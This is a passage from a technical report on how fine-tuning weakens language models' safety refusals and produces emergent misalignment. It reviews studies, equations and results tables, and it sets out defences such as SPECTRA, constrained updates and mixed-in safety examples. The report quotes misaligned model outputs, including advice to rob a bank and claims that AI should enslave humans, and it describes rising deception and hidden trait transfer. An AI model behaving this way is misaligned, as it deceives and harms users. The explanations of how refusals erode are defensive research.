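Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion weights, because researchers can train models of that size many times on a few machines. The experiments are close to what customers do when they fine-tune open-weight partner models. For example, Asif and Amiri's medical test used Llama 3.1 8B, which customers can still fine-tune in SageMaker. The weights are the same in both places, so the same loss of safety can happen on the platform unless the platform adds something to the training.

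Closed-weight models are harder to judge because outsiders see only the finished service. Fraser and colleagues ran a smaller version of their experiment on GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca. On average, the harmful compliance rate fell after fine-tuning, whereas it had risen for the open-weight models. Scores again varied widely between models trained with different seeds.

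Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after the training. The job log showed that the service had checked the new model against OpenAI's usage policies before releasing it. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench has ten requests of that type, and the team finished with the remaining 430. It is therefore unclear from the result whether GPT-4o mini's own refusals withstand fine-tuning better than Llama's or whether OpenAI restored refusals that the training had weakened. The distinction hardly matters to a customer of OpenAI's service, but it does matter to an Azure customer, because Microsoft runs the training there and need not do what OpenAI does.

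GPT-4o mini refused more often after training on Dolly, but some of its answers to the hate-speech requests it did fulfil were more abusive than anything the researchers had seen from the base model. A customer who looked only at the refusal rate would have missed this.

The two closed-weight results therefore differ. In 2023, fine-tuning on harmless data increased the number of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, while in 2025 it reduced the number from GPT-4o mini. They concern OpenAI's service, which is closing, and do not cover GPT-4.1 (the model in the insurer's example) or GPT-5.

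In Nakao and Takemoto's tests of 72 models, larger and more recent models obeyed fewer harmful instructions, and the median violation rate was 24% for closed-weight models and 73% for open-weight ones. Size and age therefore help somewhat in guessing how safe a model is before fine-tuning, but the tests didn't measure how much of that safety survives it. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests has more safety to lose than one that refuses few. Larger models also contain more knowledge, so an equal loss of refusals does more harm in them. Results from small models suggest that erosion is common enough for customers to test for it when they fine-tune a large hosted model, but the percentages are not reliable estimates for larger models.

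## When narrow training changes a model's behaviour in general

Besides weakening a model's safeguards against harmful requests, fine-tuning can make the model offer harmful views or advice to people who didn't ask for them. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model gave a user who needed money quickly a list of suggestions that began with robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

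### How it differs from lost refusals

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a change in behaviour as emergent misalignment only if the question and the harmful content of the answer both lie outside the subject of the training data, and a general loss of ability does not explain the change. A model trained on bad medical advice that then gives bad medical advice does not qualify, because it has only learned its task.

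A model can develop emergent misalignment and still refuse harmful requests about as often as before. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on risky financial advice. It began to give harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to a standard set of harmful requests did not change strongly. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and each model's average refusal rate changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points. A customer who tests a fine-tuned model only with harmful requests, as most studies of refusal loss do, could easily miss the problem.

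### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, some proposing that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

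*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching version is harmless because nobody needs to assume bad intentions to explain the assistant's answers.

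Later work found that training on the teaching control can also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and then worded the test questions like the training requests, as material for a class, and 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%.

### OpenAI's work on the cause and the cure

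Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each subject, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Whatever the subject, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so skimming a training file may not reveal the problem. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as badly, so the effect can't simply be the loss of that training.

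The team then looked inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each list down into a few recurring patterns, or features, from a large stock, here 2.1 million. Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and tested whether each one affected behaviour. If a is a list of activations and v the direction of a feature, they replaced a with

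a′ = a + c · v,

where a positive c strengthens the feature and a negative c weakens it.

The feature with the most control over misalignment responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is an easy way for the model to fit a file of bad advice, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

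*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the training prompts. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. The two findings are compatible if training strengthens a persona but the question determines how strongly the model expresses it.

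The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the usual test. Wang and colleagues retrained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. About 120 examples brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%. Some behaviours in a broader test did not fully return to their original level.

Later work gives reasons for caution. In Rao and colleagues' experiments on financial advice, the corrective answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once the lengths matched. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o as many as 10,000 harmless examples. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the misaligned share was ten times as high, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. The share was still small, so the treatment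 had worked well, though not completely.

### Newer and larger models

GPT-4.1 is more strongly affected than GPT-4o. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on the original secure and insecure code and asked them Betley and colleagues' eight main test questions. A judge model scored how well aligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
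|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

The result for GPT-4.1 matters most to cloud customers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public service would fine-tune, and the model is also on Azure's list of models that customers can fine-tune.

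Open-weight models vary more. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 of them on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared the results with training on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B, became misaligned with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more affected.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size among models of 4 to 70 billion weights. They express the change in each kind of bad behaviour as a share of the room that was left for it to get worse:

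Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over eight kinds of behaviour and 13 datasets, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.57 and Llama 3.3 70B, which Azure listed for fine-tuning in May, scored 0.31. The two newest models scored lowest, with Gemma 4 31B at 0.08 and Qwen3.8 27B at 0.001. The Qwen model's score may be low because its unusual design meant that LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, so a different training method might affect it more.

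### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Bad behaviour can also reach a model through examples that contain nothing bad. Businesses often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that the student can pick up the teacher's traits from text with no apparent connection to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the version later published in *Nature*, summarised in Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers told GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree, such as owls. They then had it write data made up only of numbers and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the result. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A misaligned teacher passed on its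 misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. A simplified version of the mathematical argument shows why. Let Δ now stand for the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output on the training prompts moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the same base model and takes one small step towards those outputs, its weights change by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

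Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

Subliminal learning depends strongly, but not entirely, on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this in small models trained on number sequences. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models differed in both starting weights and the order of their original training data, 19% did, by a median of less than one percentage point.

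If the insurer has already fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on faulty advice and uses that fine-tuned model to write sample letters for a second GPT-4.1 job, the letters could read well and still pass the fault to the second model. Letters from the original GPT-4.1 would not pose this risk. This fits the earlier finding that a Llama model lost little safety when it trained on its own answers. The customer therefore needs to know which model wrote the examples and how that model had been fine-tuned. So far, though, the best evidence comes from simple traits such as a favourite animal.

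### A company's flawed code and a clinic's poor advice

Few customers would train a model on 6,000 deliberately bad answers, but a software company might train a coding assistant on its own code, some of which has unnoticed security holes. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers, even mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure. The insecure share of most companies' code is presumably lower.

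The standard questions may understate the risk for a coding assistant. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rates rose to 22% and 31% when a system message asked for the answer as a Python string. A coding assistant regularly receives prompts that look like code. A company's training file would also contain plenty of sound code, which might weaken the link between code-like prompts and bad behaviour, but the experiment did not test that mixture.

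Poor medical advice is more worrying. In Wang and colleagues' training mixtures, a 25% share of subtly wrong health answers was enough to cause mild misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice and found misalignment in all of them, although their test included questions about human safety, which are close to the subject of the training. Format may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues found much less misalignment when they rewrote bad medical content as code. A clinic that trains a chatbot on years of unchecked answers to patients therefore seems more at risk than the software company.

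A customer cannot judge a dataset's danger just by counting its errors. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a bad dataset led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% led to them only 20% of the time. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to read samples of a training file and predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour would increase. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 49% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A purpose-built forecasting system reached 70%.

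Reinforcement fine-tuning has the same weakness if the grader rewards the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it too became misaligned. A clinic whose grader rewards reassuring replies could accidentally reward inaccurate answers too, since reassuring replies are sometimes wrong.

Customers can reduce the risk by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests on code, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The safe stopping points came within a single epoch, but Azure saves a checkpoint only at the end of each epoch. Early stopping failed on medical advice, where misalignment appeared too soon. Lowering the learning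 rate is easier. On GPT-4o, a rate of 0.03 times the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

### Low rates, sensitive tests and artificial data

Betley and colleagues' 20% figure is probably too high as a general estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, they chose the eight questions behind it after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same answers by using different judges and slightly different cut-off rules. They also trained a Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and counted 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that the training data was malicious or wrong.

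These objections cast more doubt on the precise figures than on the effect itself. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and two judges, and compared nearly every dataset of bad answers with good answers to the same prompts. Training on the good answers caused almost no misalignment. Part of Ministral's high score may still reflect lost ability, since it also did nearly 7 points worse on general tests. Costa and Vicente found no clear loss of general knowledge in their four models, so lost ability is unlikely to explain their results.

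Sensitivity to wording is not reassuring, because a model can pass the standard questions and still fail on prompts that resemble its training data. It also means that rates measured on one set of questions do not carry over to another.

The artificial datasets are a more serious limitation. In most of these experiments, every bad answer was deliberate and written by a model. When Wang and colleagues trained on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Real business errors are scattered and accidental, and may not push a model consistently in one direction. The experiments show that a customer could cause emergent misalignment unintentionally, but not how often this happens.

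### What a check for four kinds of harm would miss

A check limited to the categories Azure tests (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) would catch some misaligned answers, such as violent advice. But it could easily pass a model that recommends a Ponzi scheme, gives subtly wrong medical advice or lies to the user.

Deception rose more than any other behaviour in nine of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets. A check that didn't test for deception could miss much of the change in Gemma 4, whose scores rose by 0.43 for deception but only 0.05 for abusive content, 0.03 for dangerous content and 0.01 for discrimination. Deception was already common in these tests before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% depending on the model. For a model that started at 60%, a score of 0.43 would mean a rise to about 77%.

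A misaligned model may pass a test made up only of harmful requests by refusing them all. A better test would also ask the model ordinary open-ended questions, some in the format of the customer's training data, and compare its honesty and advice with the base model's.

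## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals and how training can preserve them

Training a model on a file of claims letters can change how it answers a request for weapons, even though the file contains no such requests. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Safety training may affect little more than the first words of an answer, so that small changes undo it. Training on a task may disturb the internal signals that lead to refusal. The model may forget how to refuse because the customer's file contains no refusals. Some harmless examples may also move the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. The explanations overlap, but each suggests a different way to protect a model.

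### The first few words of an answer

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training takes a shortcut by making these openings likely and changing little else, because even a model without safety training will usually continue "I apologize, but I cannot" as a refusal. The plain pretrained version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with those five words.

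To find where safety training has its effect, the researchers compared the two versions of a model token by token. Let p(v) be the probability that the safety-trained version gives to v as the next token, and q(v) the probability that the pretrained version gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at that position is

D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two versions agree and grows as they differ. Suppose that only two openings are possible, a refusal and a compliant one. If the safety-trained version gives the refusal a probability of 0.98 and the pretrained version gives it 0.30, the divergence is 1.09. If the two give some later token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, it is 0.005. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along ready-made harmful answers, so both versions always had the same text in front of them.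 For Llama and Gemma alike, it was far higher at the first few tokens than afterwards.

How developers train models may explain this. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In later training, the developer scores the model's own answers, and a model that always refuses immediately never produces the partly harmful answers from which it could learn to stop partway.

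Nearly every answer in a customer's file starts by complying with the request. Training on the file makes the model more likely to start this way in general, and once it starts a harmful answer like this, its safety training does little to stop it from continuing. Qi and colleagues took measurements while fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. The probabilities of the first tokens changed most, and six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful compliance from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmless data plausibly weakens refusals by changing the same first tokens, but this is an inference from the experiment with harmful data.

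Later work shows that safety training can reach deeper into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the safety examples in stages, measuring how far each lowered the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average on this measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, but weak in the tokens of the answer itself. The model therefore has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary safety training has not taught it to use that information partway through an answer.

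### Refusal directions inside the model

Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that goes with refusal, much as OpenAI's team found one for a toxic persona. They average the activations at one layer over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

A direction r in the model's activations is a refusal direction if strengthening it makes the model refuse and weakening it makes the model comply. Fine-tuning could weaken refusals by reducing activity along r or by rotating r itself.

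Asif and Amiri tracked both in Llama 3.1 8B, using several refusal directions together. They also measured how much of each training update acted on those directions. If Δh is the change that an update makes to the activations for a harmful prompt, and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, their score is

interference = |P Δh| / |Δh|.

As harmful compliance rose during training, activity along the original directions fell, the directions rotated, and the interference score rose. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting is not an adequate explanation. However, they fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning on a file of claims letters.

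The effect looks milder in one case of harmless fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, examined a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that another group had fine-tuned on medical data. At the layer they studied, the output along the refusal direction was about a quarter lower than in the base model. Almost all of the drop came from a weaker signal from earlier layers rather than from changes to that layer's own weights. The base model's refusal direction still worked in the medical model, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the medical training had overwritten it.

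Safety does not seem to have its own region of the weights that a platform could protect while leaving the rest free for the customer's task. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models for one. They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made the harmful training more harmful, but it also made the mathematics training more effective. The subspace seems to contain the directions in which changes to the weights have a large effect, whatever the training is for.

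Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, but it reduced accuracy in mathematics faster.

These results are compatible with a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, but two groups can spread over the same space and still differ on average along one direction. For example, basketball players and jockeys both vary in height and weight, but their average heights are far apart. A model can therefore have a measurable refusal direction in its activations even if the weights that produce it also affect other behavior. Shared weights would also explain why training on claims letters affects refusals.

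### Forgetting, and harmless data that resembles harmful data

Neural networks often lose a skill when further training does not exercise it. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested whether including safety examples in fine-tuning prevents this loss. They started from a plain pretrained Llama 3 8B. The customer data consisted of 1,000 school mathematics problems, with up to half replaced by harmful examples in some runs. The model saw the safety examples before the customer data in some runs and together with it in others. The table shows the share of harmful test prompts that drew a harmful answer after training.

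| Safety examples | Customer data all harmless | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, before the customer's data | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 10,000, before the customer's data | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| 1,000, together with the customer's data | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15.7% |

Including a thousand safety examples in the customer's fine-tuning protected the model better than training it on ten thousand beforehand, as one would expect if a model loses safety behavior that later training doesn't reinforce. When the customer's data was entirely harmless, the model stood to lose little safety in this test, and the two approaches differed by only a few percentage points.

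The remaining explanation concerns the data. During training, each example has a gradient, a list showing how the loss on that example would change if each weight moved slightly. Call the gradient of a customer's example g₁ and that of a harmful example g₂. A small training step on the customer's example, with learning rate η, changes the loss on the harmful example by about

−η · (g₁ · g₂).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g₁ · g₂ is positive, the loss on the harmful example falls, and the harmful answer becomes more likely. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) compared the gradients and activations of harmless examples with those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples most similar to the harmful ones weakened the model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* adds that harmless data can weaken refusals in general when it trains the model to answer questions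 it would initially have refused.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

In a test by Fraser and colleagues, a Llama model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers than when trained on other people's, although it got no more practice in refusing. Forgetting alone cannot explain this difference. The result fits the gradient account, since answers to which the model already assigns high probability have a low loss and move the weights only slightly.

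How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on the training data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models with the same recipe and measured their refusals on seven test sets. Refusal rates fell by at most 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics, but by 26 to 44 points after training on Dolly's general instructions. Neither dataset is meant to teach refusal, so if lack of practice alone explained the losses, they should be closer together. The losses also varied by model. After training on programming data, the refusal rate fell by 64.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.3 points for Qwen3 4B.

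The finding on mathematics conflicts with Asif and Amiri's earlier result, in which fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics reduced its safety as much as fine-tuning it on medical questions. Seth and colleagues measured a drop of only 2.8 points in the same model. The two teams used different tests and training settings, either of which could explain the difference, so it would be rash to treat mathematics as a safe subject for fine-tuning.

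Ham and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about the cause than it first appears. Practice in refusing would help under any of the four explanations, because it restores the refusal openings, strengthens the internal signal and counteracts the pull of the customer's data. Chhabra and colleagues' repair, described below, gives better evidence about the internal signal. Strengthening the refusal direction in fine-tuned models usually reduced harmful compliance, so the weakened signal is probably part of the cause.

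All four explanations probably describe parts of one process. Training on the customer's examples changes weights that refusal also depends on, by an amount that varies with the data and the model. The refusal signal weakens, the first words of the answer change, and no example in the training file corrects the error. None of these studies tests all four explanations on the same model and the same harmless data, so the relative importance of each explanation is unclear.

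### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

If fine-tuning makes a model forget its refusals, the simplest defence is to add harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training file. This doesn't require access to the weights, and in principle a customer can do it on any service that accepts example answers. It is less clear how much this lowers task performance.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on three harmless tasks: judging the sentiment of text, sorting news stories by topic and solving school mathematics problems. The averages for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

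| Training method | Harmful compliance | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 87.2% |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 23.4% | 66.5% |
| AsFT, which keeps updates close to the directions of safety training | 17.6% | 73.8% |
| Peng and colleagues' own method | 9.8% | 87.8% |

Mixing in safety examples cut harmful compliance by almost two thirds, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 76% to 29%, which would make the model useless for the task. Ham and colleagues tested the same technique on a Llama 3 8B that they had safety-trained themselves, and its accuracy on the same test was slightly higher with the safety examples (44%) than without them (41%). The effect on accuracy evidently depends on the set-up, so a customer who adds refusals to a file has to measure task performance again as well as safety.

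### Constraining the weight update

A platform can also restrict how the customer's training changes the weights. Peng and colleagues run harmful prompts through the base model and record the inputs that reach a given layer while the model refuses. Let the columns of X be these inputs, W the layer's weights and ΔW the change that the customer's training makes. The layer's output on the harmful prompts stays the same if

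(W + ΔW)X = WX, that is, if ΔW X = 0.

To approximate this, the method finds the directions in which the recorded inputs hardly vary, builds a projection Π onto those directions, and replaces every update ΔW with ΔW Π. For example, if a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts activate only the first, the customer's training can change what the layer does with the second input but not the first.

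Peng and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a layer's inputs can also change. To a first approximation, and leaving aside a scaling factor, the change in its output is

Δy ≈ W Δh + ΔW h,

where h is the original input and Δh is the change in it. Protecting W deals only with the term ΔW h. Chhabra and colleagues' medical model shows that the other term matters, since most of its loss arrived from earlier layers. But for a fixed prompt, the inputs to a layer can change only if weights before it have changed. An exact constraint on every layer would therefore be enough. The argument for a second constraint is that the projection is approximate and covers only some of the weights.

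The second constraint uses a sparse autoencoder to identify features tied to refusal. The training loss then penalizes changes from those features' original activity on harmful prompts. On all four models, the combination had the lowest average harmful compliance of the methods Peng and colleagues tested. Average accuracy did not fall on three of the models and barely fell on Mistral.

This success does not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who warned that methods of this type would reduce usefulness along with harm. They derived their subspaces from the weight changes made by safety training, whereas Peng and colleagues start from the activations that harmful prompts produce. However, Peng and colleagues' method requires full access to the model and a sparse autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A platform could meet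 these requirements, but a customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on Azure could not.

Another method, from Asif and Amiri, freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations instead, penalising any edit that acts along the refusal directions. They report that the resulting model complies with harmful requests at a rate close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues limit how far training can change the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, which follows directly from their explanation of why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

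### Training under a refusal-trained teacher

Ham and colleagues noticed that safety examples and customer examples often pull the weights in opposing directions. When they trained the pretrained model on both together, this happened in 35% of the gradients they compared. Their solution is a second model, a teacher, which they first train to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The customer's model then learns from two sources at once:

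L = (average loss on the customer's examples that the teacher accepts) + αT² · (average KL divergence from the teacher on safety examples).

The teacher discards customer examples whose prompts look harmful. On the safety examples, the customer's model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, which give it more information than a single written refusal would. T is a temperature that evens out the probabilities, and α sets the weight of the safety part. With both parts, the share of opposing gradients fell to 30%.

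When the customer's data was harmless, the teacher made little difference to safety. Harmful compliance was 0.9% with the teacher and 0.7% with plain joint training, though the teacher raised accuracy in mathematics from 46.9% to 48.8%. When half of the customer's examples were harmful, the teacher reduced harmful compliance from 7.3% to 0.9%. Most of that benefit probably came from filtering out examples, since matching the teacher's probabilities did not improve safety in a separate test without the filter. The filter also rejected about 2% of the harmless mathematics prompts and 23% of a set of harmless general instructions.

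The method also differs from how customers fine-tune partner models today because it starts from the pretrained model and adds safety training during the customer's job. The platform therefore needs a version of the model that has not yet had safety training. Meta publishes such versions of Llama, but OpenAI would have to supply one for a closed GPT model. The platform's few thousand safety examples would then have to replace OpenAI's own safety training or be combined with it.

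### Restoring refusals without retraining

Some methods repair refusals after fine-tuning, so the customer's training job does not have to change. One of them, SPECTRA (Chhabra et al., 2026), strengthens the refusal signal by editing the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training.

The first step is to find the refusal direction r in the base model and scale it to length 1. The researchers then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and record what a chosen layer, with weights W, produces. From these outputs they extract the few directions that account for most of the activity, and build a projection Π that keeps only those directions. The new weights are

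W′ = W + α · r rᵀ Π W,

where α is a small number that sets the strength of the repair. If the layer used to produce the output h for some input, it now produces

h′ = h + β r, with β = α · (rᵀ Π h).

The repair therefore adds more of the refusal direction when the output already contains some of it. For example, if a layer has two outputs, r is (1, 0), Π keeps only the first output, and α is 0.5, the repair changes the output for a harmful prompt from (4, 1) to (6, 1), and for a harmless one from (0.2, 3) to (0.3, 3). One of the paper's tests used α values of only 0.010 and 0.015. If fine-tuning had removed the signal completely, β would be zero and the repair would do nothing, so the method relies on most of the signal remaining, as it did in the medical Llama.

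Chhabra and colleagues tried SPECTRA on five public models that other groups had fine-tuned. The table shows each model's compliance with harmful requests from its own field and its accuracy on a test of its specialist task.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful compliance before | After | Task accuracy before | After | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 77.5% | 77.5% | +0.2 points |
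| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 65.2% | 63.0% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 70.0% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 68.0% | 66.7% | +1.3 points |

The financial Gemma improved most, from about 102 harmful answers out of 142 to 10. It also had the largest side effects, losing 5 points on a general reading test and refusing slightly more of 1,000 harmless instructions. The financial Llama hardly changed, going from 12 harmful answers to 10. Other repair methods in the comparison increased false refusals much more, by an average of 7.5 to 94 points.

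These figures come from two older models of 7 and 9 billion weights. Chhabra and colleagues chose the settings separately for each model, so a customer can expect some trial and error. Even before the repair, the three Llama models complied with none of the plain harmful requests from a general test set. The repair improved their results on specialist requests and their resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals.

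### Comparing the methods and their costs

Researchers usually test a new defence on their own choice of data and models, which makes published results hard to compare. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) reviewed 24 defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared. Their software, also called SafeTuneBed, runs different methods on the same tasks and tests.

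The first comparison, on Llama 2 7B Chat, suggests that a defence against malicious customers can leave honest customers with a less safe model. One defence it tested, Lisa, alternates between the customer's data and safety data and limits how far the weights move. When 30% of the training examples were harmful, Lisa was clearly better than ordinary LoRA. With general instructions as the rest of the data, harmful compliance was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% without. But when all the data was harmless, Lisa's rate reached 39% on some tasks, while LoRA's stayed between 12% and 25%.

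Seth and colleagues built a broader library, SafeTune, at the company Lexsi Labs. It covers repairs to the finished weights, changes to the training itself, further training against harmful answers (called unlearning), and adjustments to the activations while the model runs. The simplest repair to the weights is task arithmetic:

θ′ = θ(fine-tuned) + α · [θ(safer) − θ(reference)],

where θ stands for all the weights of a model. The bracket is the change that extra safety training made to a reference copy, and the repair adds a multiple of that change to the customer's model. The table shows average refusal rates on the seven test sets, with one representative method of each type.

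| Model and training data | Original model | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
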